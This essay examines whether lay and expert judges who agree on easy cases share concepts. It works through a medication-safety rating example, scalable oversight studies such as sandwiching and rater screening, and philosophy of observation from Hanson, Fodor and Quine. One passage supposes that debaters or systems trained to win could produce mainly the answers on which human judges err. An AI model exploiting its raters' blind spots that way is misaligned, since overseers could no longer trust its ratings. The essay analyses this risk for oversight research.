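# Whether agreement on easy cases shows that lay and expert judges share the same concepts

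## The argument from easy cases

Experts and laypeople often give the same verdict on easy cases. The argument from easy cases is that this agreement shows they see the same things and apply the same concept, so a layperson could, with some help, stand in for an expert on harder cases. Philosophers of science and of language have long disputed its steps, and psychologists' comparisons of experts with novices bear on it. The argument also matters in practice because laypeople now judge much of the work of AI systems.

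Suppose a company has an AI system that answers questions about medication, and it asks two people to mark each answer "safe to follow" or "not safe". The lay judge, who has no medical training, marks an answer safe if it sounds cautious and contains no dose that looks alarming. The expert judge, a pharmacist, assesses the dose by considering the patient's other drugs and how well the patient's kidneys are likely to clear the new one.

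A healthy woman of thirty asks what to take for a headache. The answer recommends one or two 500 mg tablets of paracetamol, no more than eight in a day, and a visit to the doctor if the headache lasts. A lay judge and a pharmacist both mark it safe. Another answer recommends that a man with toothache take twenty of the same tablets at once, and both mark it not safe. Then a man of 74 asks about a sore knee. He mentions that he takes ramipril for his blood pressure and a water tablet, and that his last blood test showed weak kidneys. The answer is gently worded and full of caveats. It recommends ibuprofen at the lowest dose on the packet, with food, for a few days only, and a visit to the doctor if the pain goes on. The lay judge marks it safe without hesitating. The pharmacist marks it not safe, because taking ibuprofen with those two drugs can cause acute kidney failure in someone whose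 kidneys are already weak.

Someone who had seen only the headache and the toothache could reason as follows:

1. On easy cases, the lay judge and the expert judge give matching verdicts.
2. The verdicts match because both judges respond to the same observable features.
3. Judges who respond to the same features share the concept (here, the concept of an answer that is safe to follow).
4. Judges who share the concept will agree on hard cases too, once the lay judge has had practice or help.

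Premise 2 is one explanation of the count in Premise 1, but the example already contains a rival explanation: the two judges use different criteria (the features they actually rely on) that happen to give the same result for headaches and toothaches. Premise 2 also depends on both judges being able to observe the same features, which anyone who holds that observation is theory-laden (dependent on the observer's background theory) will dispute. Premise 3 depends on what it is to share a concept, and philosophers disagree about that.

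Premise 4 is a prediction and the premise with practical value, but it is weaker than it looks. The lay judge might fully understand what "safe to follow" means and still not know that ibuprofen and ramipril interact. The premise also depends on what counts as "help". If the pharmacist tells him her verdict, he will agree with her, but his agreement then can't substitute for hers. The premise is interesting only if the help stops short of giving him the expert's answer.

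### Why oversight research needs something like it

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements. People compare a system's outputs, and training pushes the system towards what they prefer. As systems improve, people become unable to judge the outputs reliably. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on the human side of this problem, describes scalable oversight as the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system's behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it. It assumes that the system knows more about the task than its raters do. The proposed remedy is to reduce hard problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably, for example by giving the rater an AI assistant or by letting two strong models debate in front of a human judge.

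The same agenda mentions that people without expertise can judge whether to trust an expert's message from its tone, confidence or crispness, and it raises the question of whether AI systems give off similar signals. The lay judge works in a similar way. Such signals are surface cues that anyone can detect, and they often accompany the feature that experts care about. In the ibuprofen answer, the cue and the feature do not occur together.

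Reducing hard questions to easy ones only helps if the human correctly answers the easy questions that reach him. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post by AISI researchers, models the human as a function from questions to (probabilistic) answers and supposes that he is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ. If μ is the distribution of questions that people normally receive, a small ε gives no assurance of safety, because debaters trained to win produce their own distribution, and most of it may fall inside the small region where the human errs. In the medication example, the lay judge might be wrong about two in a hundred ordinary answers, and a system that has learned to please him might produce mainly answers like those two.

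Some methods rely on premise 4 more openly. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes easy-to-hard generalization, in which researchers train an evaluator on easier problems and use it to supervise harder ones, assuming that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one.

The main experimental design in this field tests the prediction. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned it into a research programme. The researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person and less capable than a specialist. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model by any technique they like, with no input from specialists, including anything specialists have already written. Once the non-experts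 are convinced that the model performs well, they stop, and the specialists judge whether they succeeded. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design by asking whether a group of non-clinicians could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The researchers hope to find a technique so dependable that people can eventually do without the specialists' check. Until then, skipping the check would mean assuming premise 4 instead of testing it.

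Their own experiment was a simplified version that used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so nobody needed to act as the expert. Participants who could chat with the model scored about 10 percentage points above the model alone, and up to 36 points above their own unaided scores. On each of the two tasks, the team excluded one participant in five, because that person did far better unaided than the others (84% against 57% on specialist exam questions) and hardly counted as a non-expert.

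Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and proposed that part of these gains came from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise taking the model's word. This fits the finding that, on the exam questions, participants who went beyond a single turn of conversation with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Someone who follows this policy will often match the answer key without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, so the gains are weaker evidence than they appear to be that lay judges with help converge on the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues then ran their own study, using questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to and a model that was right 75% of the time. They found no overall advantage for the protocols they tested, although participants who read arguments for both answers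 did better when the model was wrong.

The form of the help matters too. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied the narrower task of checking facts in AI outputs. Raters who saw an AI assistant's explanation, confidence and label relied on it too much, while those who saw only search results and evidence trusted it more appropriately.

Researchers still use sandwiching. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied it to writing requirements for websites, though in their large-scale runs one language model simulated the non-expert and another did the scoring. The methods are little used outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in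 production.

### Screening raters on known answers

Developers make more routine use of the argument when they choose raters. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human preferences, the researchers labelled a set of items themselves and measured how often each candidate rater agreed with them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives soft cutoffs of 75% agreement, both for flagging sensitive text and for comparing outputs. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), OpenAI gave no further such information for GPT-4 and later work. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement with experts and agreement among the raters themselves as the two standard screening criteria.

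Developers can also mix items with known answers into the ordinary work, a practice that *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes as fundamental and widespread in crowdsourcing. These items tend to be easy ones, whose answers are least disputed. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest comparisons and 65% of the hardest.

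Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, explicitly prefer easy items. They use a reward model to estimate the probability p that people will prefer one reply to another, and keep the items where p is furthest from 1/2. In a trial with 90 annotators, those who answered all of these questions correctly were also more accurate on the remaining items than those who missed at least one. The questions are meant to measure commitment, that is, whether an annotator is trying or clicking at random, and easy items suit that purpose very well. But a developer who takes the same score as proof that a rater can handle hard items is assuming premise 4.

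Screening can include ambiguous items as well as clear ones. *QuALITY* (2021), a set of reading-comprehension questions, used a ten-question entry test with two deliberately ambiguous questions, and candidates had to recognise at least one of them as ambiguous. Of 148 candidates, 45 passed.

### What makes a case easy

The argument changes a good deal depending on how "easy" is defined. Suppose first that a case is easy when everyone agrees on it, which in the example means that the lay judge and the pharmacist give the same verdict. Their rate of agreement on easy cases is then 100%, whoever the lay judge is. Even if he judged 200 answers by tossing a coin, he would agree with the pharmacist on about 100 of them, and those would count as the easy cases.

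Premise 1 is then true because of how E was selected. The judges would match perfectly on E whether or not they respond to the same features, so the match favours neither hypothesis. The size of E could be informative, but only when compared with the agreement expected by chance. If the expert marks 90% of the answers safe, and the lay judge marks a random 90% of all the answers safe, they will agree on average on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers.

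In practice the selection is usually milder, because researchers select items on which some judges agree and use them to test other judges. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a study in which two people coded 200 turns of conversation. For most fields, the researchers built the answer key only from the items on which both people agreed, which were 86% to 96% of the total. They then chose language models to do the remaining work by how well the models agreed with that key. The models could have failed, so their success is evidence, but not about the 4% to 14% of items that the researchers had removed, which were presumably the ones where the codebook was hardest to apply.

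"Everyone" is also ambiguous, because lay judges may agree among themselves and still disagree with experts. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) reports a comparison of this sort for the labelling of medical abstracts. The researchers scored difficulty by how far crowd workers' labels departed from a reference, which was expert labels in the test data and a model's predictions in the training data. In the training data, those scores correlated only weakly, at about 0.3, with agreement among the workers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) instead considers agreement among experts, and calls a task "crisp" if it has clear evaluation criteria and experts reliably agree on it. If pharmacists all reject the ibuprofen answer and lay judges all accept it, the answer is easy by both the expert and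 the lay standard. Premise 1 is no longer trivial under either standard, and the sore knee is a counterexample to it.

Judges' speed and confidence offer another way to identify easy cases, and a researcher can measure them without comparing verdicts, but neither is a reliable sign. The lay judge is fast and confident about the ibuprofen because he sees nothing in the answer that would make him slow down. AISI's agenda mentions another problem with speed: a person who allocates time optimally should decide quickly on very easy choices and also on very hard ones, where further thought is not worth the time. Confidence can also mislead. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants who researched a model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Requiring the pharmacist to be fast and confident too would help, since she would probably pause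 over the blood test, but it would not exclude cases in which each judge is quick and sure of a different verdict.

On the remaining definition, a case is easy when a correct verdict takes no specialist inference. This makes premise 1 a substantive claim, since two judges can disagree about an item that calls for no pharmacology. But only a specialist can apply the definition. To the lay judge the ibuprofen question looks just like the headache question, and only someone who knows about the interaction can classify them differently. A researcher cannot classify them by asking judges for their reasons either, because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, people can easily judge whether a picture contains a bus even though it is hard to specify what makes the judgement correct.

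This definition also makes it harder to infer agreement on hard cases from agreement on easy ones. It classes items as hard exactly when pharmacology affects the verdict, so the easy items don't test whether a lay judge knows any pharmacology. A lay judge who had never heard of drug interactions and one who had read about them for a month could get the same score on the easy items but disagree about the man with the sore knee.

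## Whether lay and expert judges observe the same thing

Premise 2 attributes the judges' matching verdicts to features that both can observe. The logical empiricists, an influential school of philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century, similarly wanted to test scientific theories against reports that anyone could check. In 1952 Carl Hempel proposed that such reports state publicly ascertainable facts about physical objects, such as a pointer coinciding with a mark on a dial or a patient's skin changing colour. If he was right, a layperson and an expert start from the same evidence and differ only in what they infer from it. According to the January 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), most philosophers of science have given up looking for a universal language for such reports.

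One argument against neutral reports is that observation is theory-laden. This may mean that background theory changes how things look, what an observer notices, or what the observer's report means. These three claims have different consequences for two judges who agree.

### What training adds to looking

In *Patterns of Discovery*, the philosopher Hanson (1965) quotes an example from the physicist Pierre Duhem. A visitor enters a laboratory and finds a table covered with apparatus, including an electric cell, silk-covered copper wire, small cups of mercury and an iron bar that carries a mirror. A physicist is pushing metal pins into small openings. The bar swings, and the mirror throws a band of light that moves back and forth along a scale. The visitor can watch all this as well as the physicist can. But if he asks what the physicist is doing, the physicist will say he is measuring the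 electrical resistance of the spools, not that he is studying the swings of an iron bar. If the visitor wants to know why, the physicist will tell him to take a course in electricity.

Hanson concludes that the visitor must learn some physics before he can see what the physicist sees. In his own example, a physicist and a layperson look at an X-ray tube, and both are aware of the same glass and metal object. The physicist also sees that the tube would irradiate a photographic plate below it, and that its target must be a metal with a high melting point because it has no water jacket.

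Hanson rejects the obvious reply that both people see the same thing and the physicist then interprets it. His reason is that interpreting is an activity, so a person can be halfway through it. A historian can be halfway through interpreting a war, but nobody is ever halfway through seeing a line drawing of a cube as a box viewed from above. Hanson argues that the physicist looking at the tube does nothing more than the layperson does.

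In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi describes how a layperson becomes an expert. He imagines a medical student learning to diagnose lung disease from X-rays. At first the student sees only the shadows of the heart and ribs and a few blotches between them, and the radiologists seem to be inventing what they describe. After some weeks of listening and looking at new cases, he starts to forget the ribs and see the lungs, and eventually he can pick out scars, old infections and signs of acute disease. An expert may be unable to list what she relies on. Polanyi argued that we know some things only by relying on our awareness of them while we attend to something else, and that we are unsure what those things are or don't know at all.

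Thomas Kuhn made a similar point in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In a photograph from a bubble chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, a student sees confused and broken lines, while a physicist sees a record of familiar events.

None of these examples is an experiment, and Duhem's visitor sees the light move just as the physicist does. The examples show that a trained person can learn things by looking that an untrained person cannot. Hanson also accepts that a schoolboy and a physicist both see that the tube will smash if somebody drops it, because both know what happens to glass. On his account, how far two people see the same thing depends on how much relevant knowledge they share. This supports premise 2 in some easy cases. The lay judge and the pharmacist both know that twenty painkillers at once are too many, so both can see that the answer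 about the toothache is dangerous.

### Seeing a thing and seeing that something is so

Fred Dretske's *Seeing and Knowing* (1969) distinguishes two kinds of seeing, which helps to say what lay and expert judges have in common. In the simple sense, a person sees a thing if it looks some way to him and he can visually tell it apart from its surroundings. He needs no belief about what it is, so he can see a tumour on an X-ray film and take it for the shadow of a rib. Seeing that something is so is a way of coming to know a fact. To see that the shadow is a tumour, a person must correctly believe that it is one and must have reached that belief through how things look. He often needs background knowledge to do this.

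If premise 2 means seeing in the simple sense, it is true but doesn't explain much. Both judges see the word "ramipril" in the question about the sore knee, yet they give opposite verdicts. Seeing the same words therefore doesn't guarantee the same verdict, so matching verdicts must depend on something more.

If premise 2 is about seeing that something is so, it could explain the match, but it needs its own evidence. The pharmacist sees that the paracetamol answer is safe partly because she sees that the woman is young and healthy and has mentioned no other drugs. The lay judge, reading the same question, may see only that the answer is cautiously worded and contains no frightening number.

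### Whether theory changes how things look

Kuhn based his case for theory-laden perception partly on an experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman. They gave people brief glimpses of playing cards, some of which had the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. People at first reported the normal card, a red four of hearts. They said that something looked wrong only after repeated exposures, and later they described the card correctly. Kuhn inferred that things look different to people with different concepts, and so to scientists with rival theories.

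Fodor (1984), in *Observation Reconsidered*, replied with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. According to the usual explanation, a viewer unconsciously takes the figures for three-dimensional corners and judges one line to be further away, which makes it look longer. This seems to show that background knowledge affects perception. But a person who knows from measuring the lines that they are equal still sees one as longer, and Fodor asked why this knowledge has no effect.

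He answered that perception involves inference but can draw on only a small, fixed part of what a person knows. He called such perceptual mechanisms modular. They can use the kind of geometry that creates the illusion, but not the result of measuring the lines. If they cannot use physics either, a physicist and a layperson will see an X-ray tube the same way, although the physicist knows more about it.

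Paul Churchland disagreed. In a 1979 book he had proposed bringing children up to perceive the world in the terms of modern physics, so that on a beach they would hear atmospheric compression waves instead of the roar of the surf. In his reply to Fodor, *Perceptual Plasticity and Theoretical Neutrality* (1988), he argued that long training may overcome an illusion that persists when people have only just learned about it. People who wear lenses that turn the visual image upside down are badly disoriented at first but adapt if they keep the lenses on, and trained musicians hear structure in a piece that other people miss. He also denied that modules would make observation neutral. If everybody's perception depends on the same built-in assumptions, people will agree, but the assumptions could still be false. Nearly everyone sees the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal, for example, though they are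 the same length.

The disagreement about training is narrower than it seems. Fodor accepted that experience can alter perceptual mechanisms, since children in China grow up hearing Chinese as words, but he denied that every kind of learning can do this. Adapting to inverting lenses does not show that a physics course would change how a tube looks. So even if years on a ward change how a film looks to a radiologist, an hour's briefing might not do the same for a lay judge.

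Even if Fodor is right, that supports premise 2 less than one might expect. He distinguished how things look from what an observer comes to believe, and held that people use roughly everything they know in forming beliefs. A verdict of "safe" is a belief, so on his view it depends on what the judge knows. Fodor also discussed language, which is what most judges of AI systems look at. On his view, people can plausibly observe that an utterance contains a certain word, but not that it is ill-advised in the context. A medical answer that isn't safe to follow is ill-advised in this way, so Fodor himself would say that the pharmacist infers that it is unsafe rather than observing it.

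Brewer and Lambert reviewed the evidence from cognitive psychology in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*. They agreed with Fodor about illusions but concluded that theory does influence perception in other cases. In one experiment they describe, Robert Leeper first showed people a clear picture of either a young woman or an old one. When he then showed them a drawing that can look like either, almost everyone saw the woman they had seen before. Richard Gunstone and Richard White dropped an iron ball and a plastic ball in front of first-year students and asked them to record what happened. Students who had expected the heavier ball to fall faster were more likely to report seeing it do so.

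Brewer and Lambert noticed that in all such cases the stimulus was ambiguous or degraded, or the judgement was difficult. They explain the pattern by distinguishing between sensory information ("bottom-up") and expectations that come from theory ("top-down"). Expectations have a large effect when the senses supply little information. When a needle points to 10 on a clear scale, a scientist's theory is unlikely to make her see anything else.

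They give no formula, but a weighted average illustrates the idea. Suppose that two people rate how suspicious a shadow on an X-ray film looks, from 0 to 1, and that each person's rating is

r = w·s + (1 − w)·e

where s is what the image alone suggests, e is what the person expected, and w is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for clearer images. Their ratings then differ by 1 − w times the difference between their expectations. Let the expert, who has read the patient's history, start with e = 0.8 and the lay judge with e = 0.2, and let each say "suspicious" if r is above 0.5. For a clear film with s = 0.9 and w = 0.95, the ratings are 0.895 and 0.865, and both people call it suspicious. For a murky film with s = 0.5 and w = 0.3, the ratings are 0.71 and 0.29, and the verdicts are opposed.

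This is the pattern of agreement on easy cases and divergence on hard ones, and it undermines the argument from easy cases. Each person would have reached the same verdict on the clear film with any expectation between 0 and 1, so their agreement on it is no evidence of whether they share the background knowledge that will matter when the film is murky.

The history of science contains similar cases. For about fifty years after Galileo first observed Saturn, astronomers with weak telescopes typically drew it with moons or handles, and none drew a ring. Brewer and Lambert attribute this to the astronomers' belief that planets can have moons. Trained observers can also agree on something that isn't there. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which observers detected by judging subtle changes in things such as the activity of a spark. About 100 scientists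 published on the properties of N-rays. Then the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly disturbed the apparatus so that it could not produce N-rays, but the observers still reported seeing their effects.

The review is limited as evidence about experts, because few of the experiments had scientists as participants and most compared people whose expectations differed, not people with and without years of training. It also doesn't explain the disagreement over ibuprofen. The answer about the sore knee is perfectly legible, so it is an easy case perceptually. The two judges disagree when they interpret what they have read, and Brewer and Lambert think interpretation is one of the stages where theory may have its greatest effect. They cite an experiment in which music students tended to take an ambiguous passage to be about a rehearsal, while other students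 took it to be about a card game. By 1991 Fodor had also adopted the view that the data which constrain science are often not perceptual, according to *Top down and bottom up influences on observation* (Brewer and Loschky, 2005).

### Whether theory changes what judges notice

Two people can look at the same thing and attend to different features of it. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching a stone swing on a string. Both would agree that the stone eventually stops. The Aristotelian, who thinks of the stone as falling with difficulty towards the centre of the earth, would record its weight, its starting height and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo, who thinks of it as moving in part of a circle, would record the radius, the angle and the time per swing.

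Astronomers have often recorded an object without recognising it. Brewer and Lambert mention 22 observations of Uranus before its official discovery. They also describe how James Christy discovered Pluto's moon Charon in 1978. He noticed a fuzzy region on photographs of Pluto and found that it had moved in a picture taken a month later. He then went back to older photographs, many of which he had already examined carefully to calculate Pluto's orbit. Once he knew what to look for, he could use the same images to work out the moon's orbit.

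Training can help people find what they are looking for, but searching can make even experts miss other things. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. The radiologists found 55% of the nodules, while 25 people without medical training found 12%. But 20 of the 24 radiologists missed the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the untrained people noticed it.

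If the researchers had asked everyone whether the last scan contained anything that did not belong in a chest, most people in both groups would presumably have said no. They would have agreed because neither group was looking for such a thing, even though one group was much better at finding nodules.

The strongest reason to doubt premise 2 is that lay and expert judges can attend to different things. On the paracetamol answer, the lay judge attends to the tone and the dose, and the pharmacist attends to the patient's circumstances. The answer looks the same to both, and each could point out to the other what they had relied on. Their verdicts still match, so one cannot tell from the match which of these features produced them.

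Differences of attention are also easier to correct than differences in how things look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point with Arthur Worthington, who studied the splashes of falling drops in the 1870s and drew them as symmetrical. When he turned to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find that they were irregular. He then found irregular splashes among his old drawings too, which he had dismissed as accidents. Similarly, a pharmacist can tell a lay judge to check what else a patient is taking. But the lay judge may not be able to use what he notices, because a list of drugs means little to someone who doesn't know which of them interact.

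### Whether theory changes what a verdict means

Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about what happens when things burn. Priestley thought that a burning object gives off a substance called phlogiston, and Lavoisier came to think that it takes up oxygen. Priestley taught Lavoisier a test for an unknown gas. The experimenter runs a sample into a graduated tube standing upside down in water, notes the water level, adds nitric oxide (which Priestley called nitrous air), and reads the level again. Priestley believed that the change showed how much phlogiston the gas contained. After Lavoisier rejected phlogiston, he decided that the change showed the amount of free oxygen, but he still reported the same water levels.

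The example counts against any claim that rival theorists cannot share observations, since these two did. Their matching figures showed that they agreed on the water level, but they still disagreed about the gas. Quine later tried to defend a notion of observation against Hanson's attack by defining it through the agreement of witnesses, and the water level is the sort of thing he had in mind.

Someone who looks at a feverish patient with red spots might report spots, symptoms of measles, or a case of measles, and each report claims more than the last. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, which report is justified depends on how the observer's field has "operationalized" the concept, meaning what procedures it has adopted for applying it. Two observers who follow different procedures could say the same sentence about the same patient and be committed to different claims. The encyclopedia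 adds that philosophers have tended to exaggerate this problem. Scientists who argue about a blip on a Geiger counter usually disagree about what caused it, and they have no trouble understanding one another's words.

For a word like "safe", however, the rules make a difference. The encyclopedia describes research comparing home and hospital births for low-risk parents in the United States. Studies that report home births as less safe typically count deaths of infants and parents, which are rare in both settings, but leave out caesarean sections and episiotomies (surgical cuts to widen the birth canal), which are relatively common in hospitals. A researcher who counted these procedures as harms might reach a different conclusion about the same births.

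When the lay judge and the pharmacist both mark the paracetamol answer "safe to follow", he may mean that nothing in it sounds dangerous, and she may mean that it is unlikely to harm this patient. Their marks on the form match, much as the two chemists' readings did. How much two people can differ in this way and still share a concept depends on what a concept is. Kuhn, for one, thought that speakers could use different criteria and still apply a word to all the same things.

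### When theory-ladenness harms evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that many philosophers now ask why a theory's influence on observation should do any harm if the theory is correct. They reject the assumption behind the worry that experts, if their observations depend on theory, see only what they already believe. A nurse can't use a number in a notebook until she knows that it is a temperature and that the thermometer was reliable. The pharmacist's verdict on the ibuprofen is better than the lay judge's because it depends on more theory.

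Relying on a theory undermines an observation when the theory guarantees the result. Robert Millikan assumed that all electrons have the same charge when he measured it with oil drops, but his experiment could have shown that there was no single value. A sceptic can test whether a result could have been different. In the 1920s, assistants in Hans Pettersson's laboratory reported faint flashes on a screen when radiation struck silicon and certain other elements, and Ernest Rutherford's assistants did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal conditions with conditions in which no particles could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Both laboratories accepted that this discredited Pettersson's data, although they still disagreed about the physics.

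Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests another safeguard, that the theories behind an observation need not include the theory being tested. The pharmacist meets this condition when she judges the answer about the sore knee, because her knowledge of kidneys came from clinical research and not from the AI system. She would not meet it if the system proposed a new account of how kidneys clear drugs and she rejected that account because it contradicted the old one. An expert's verdict in such a case is weaker evidence than usual, and a lay judge who agreed with her because the new account sounded odd would not strengthen it.

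## Quine's observation sentences and what agreement on them shows

If background theory affects observation, we need another account of how scientists with different theories can check one another's results. The American philosopher W. V. Quine offered one in *Word and Object* (1960) and kept revising it for more than thirty years. He asked which sentences people accept or reject, and when, rather than what they see. In his sense, an observation sentence, such as "It's raining" or "That's a rabbit", is roughly one on which all speakers of the language who are present immediately give the same verdict.

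Quine's account doesn't support premise 2, the claim that matching verdicts show that two judges are responding to the same features, even though he holds that agreement is what makes a sentence observational. Quine himself gives most of the reasons why.

### Stimulus meaning and collateral information

Quine imagines a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that it means "Rabbit". He tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions and noting whether people assent or dissent.

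The linguist is trying to discover what Quine called the stimulus meaning of a sentence. A stimulation is a short pattern of input to the senses, such as the light that reaches someone's eyes over a few seconds. For one speaker at one time, the affirmative stimulus meaning of a sentence is the class of all stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it. The negative stimulus meaning is the class of those that would prompt dissent, and the stimulus meaning is the pair of classes. A glimpse too poor to judge by belongs to neither class. The classes include every stimulation that would prompt assent or dissent, even those that never occur, so the linguist can only sample them.

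The notion works best for what Quine called occasion sentences, such as "His face is dirty," which a speaker accepts or rejects each time depending on what is in front of him. "Copper oxide is green" is not an occasion sentence, because someone who has learned it will accept it whatever he is looking at.

Even with an occasion sentence, a verdict can depend on more than the present stimulation. A speaker may assent to "Gavagai?" when he sees only a movement in the grass, because he saw rabbits there earlier, which the linguist did not. Quine called such stored knowledge collateral information. The linguist can filter out this piece by asking other people at other times. But suppose a certain fly lives around rabbits and can be recognised from a distance by its long wings and erratic flight. All the local people know about this rabbit-fly, but the linguist does not. When they see one near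 a half-hidden animal, they assent to "Gavagai?", though he would not assent to "Rabbit?" on the same evidence. Asking more local people won't help him, since they all know about the fly.

Quine doubted that anything could settle whether the fly is only evidence of a rabbit or also bears on the meaning of "Gavagai". One could say that some stimulations prompt assent through understanding of the word alone, while others do so only because everyone has also learned about the fly. One could equally say that learning about the fly changed the word's meaning, so that understanding the word is now enough for assent in both cases. He thought that even a complete history of how people learned about the fly would fit both descriptions.

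Quine therefore measured how observational a sentence is by how closely its stimulus meanings match from speaker to speaker, without trying to separate meaning from information. "Red" ranks high and "Rabbit" a little lower. "Bachelor" ranks very low, because the faces that prompt people to assent to it depend on whom they know. Quine admitted that the measure doesn't detect information that everyone shares, such as knowledge of the rabbit-fly, because such information affects verdicts without reducing agreement. The measure wouldn't detect a mistake that everyone shares either, though Quine did not say so.

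He also described how to tell two kinds of disagreement apart. When a word is vague, as "red" is near the border with orange, verdicts change gradually as the colour shifts, and each speaker tends to hesitate. When people have different collateral information, their verdicts vary more irregularly and they are less likely to hesitate. The lay judge quickly called the ibuprofen answer "safe", which fits the second pattern.

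### The same verdict under the same stimulation

Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, reached his next definition in steps. He began with the idea that a sentence is observational if a speaker's verdict on it depends only on present stimulation. That is too strict, because a speaker must have learned the language to give a verdict, which means storing a great deal of information. He then allowed for whatever information is needed to understand the sentence, but this relies on the distinction between meaning and other knowledge that he had rejected. So he turned instead to what the whole community has in common, and concluded that an observation sentence is one on which all speakers of the language give the same verdict when they receive the same stimulation, so that differences in their past experience don't affect their verdicts.

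On this definition, whether a sentence is observational depends on who belongs to the community. Quine counted people as members if they could converse fluently with one another. Fluency is a matter of degree, so the community can be defined narrowly or widely. This gave him an answer to Hanson, whose physicist sees an X-ray tube where a layperson sees glass and metal. "That's an X-ray tube" can be an observation sentence for physicists without being one for everybody. Quine said that anyone who wants an absolute standard can take the community to include all speakers of the language, or most of them, to allow for exceptions such as blind people.

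In *Pursuit of Truth*, Quine (1992) applied this to laboratories. Scientists checking one another's data stop when they reach a sentence that everyone familiar with the subject accepts, which may be "Hydrogen sulphide is escaping." If they perversely kept asking for more evidence, they would mostly end up with sentences that any speaker with working senses could confirm. He allowed a few exceptions, such as the indescribable smell of an uncommon gas.

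This is a good reply to the claim that people with different training have no observations in common. It gives less support for using a lay judge in place of an expert, because the widest community shares only the sentences on which expertise makes no difference, and an expert's training is useful for the others.

### Anglers, receptors and witnesses

The 1969 definition requires that two people can receive the same stimulation. Quine used "stimulation" to mean the firing of a set of sensory receptors, and no two people share receptors. Counting stimulations as the same when corresponding receptors fire is also a problem, because two people's nerve endings may not correspond, and such details of anatomy shouldn't affect whether people understand each other. Quine had already raised this worry in a 1965 lecture.

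In 1981 Quine tried to avoid having to compare one person's receptors with another's by defining observation sentences for one speaker at a time. *Observation Sentences Revisited* (Kemp 2022) quotes his condition for a sentence to be observational for a speaker: if the speaker assents to it on one occasion, he will assent to it on any other occasion when the same total set of his receptors fires, and similarly for dissent. A sentence is observational for a community if it is observational for each member.

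The philosopher Lars Bergström pointed out in 1988 that this condition is too weak, because every member of a group could meet it and still assent to the sentence in different situations from the others. Quine found it odd that he had missed this, since he had made a similar point in a 1974 lecture. His example was the angler's sentence "I just felt a nibble". The sentence is observational for each angler, because his verdict follows what he feels through his own rod. But it is not observational for the group, because when one angler gets a bite and the angler beside him does not, they give opposite verdicts on the same occasion.

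*Pursuit of Truth* therefore defines observation sentences in two parts. A sentence is observational for a group if it meets the 1981 condition for each member and if all the members would agree in assenting to it, or in dissenting from it, when witnessing the occasion. The second part excludes the nibble and no longer requires different people's stimulations to be the same. Quine wrote that we decide whether someone counts as a witness by imagining ourselves in that person's position.

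Donald Davidson had proposed a simpler repair, locating the stimulus outside the body, in the nearest cause that two speakers share. For "Rabbit" that would usually be the rabbit. Quine declined because he wanted to explain how people get from the triggering of their senses to theories about the world. Kemp adds that, from Quine's point of view, starting with shared objects assumes what needed explaining, and that a sentence like "It's dark" has no obvious object to start from.

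Quine still needed to explain why people with different receptors agree so reliably. In 1996 he proposed a pre-established harmony between people's standards of similarity, by which two scenes that seem alike to one person usually seem alike to another. He borrowed the term from Leibniz, who believed that God had arranged for things to stay coordinated without affecting one another. In the passages that Kemp quotes, Quine instead attributes the harmony to natural selection. Animals expect similar stimulations to be followed by similar events, and those whose sense of similarity fitted their environment were better at catching prey and avoiding predators. Humans inherited their standards of similarity from common ancestors, so one person's standards also fit another's.

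That plausibly explains why people agree about rabbits. It explains much less about agreement on drug interactions, which played no part in our ancestors' survival. Two pharmacists who find the same pair of prescriptions alarming learned to do so.

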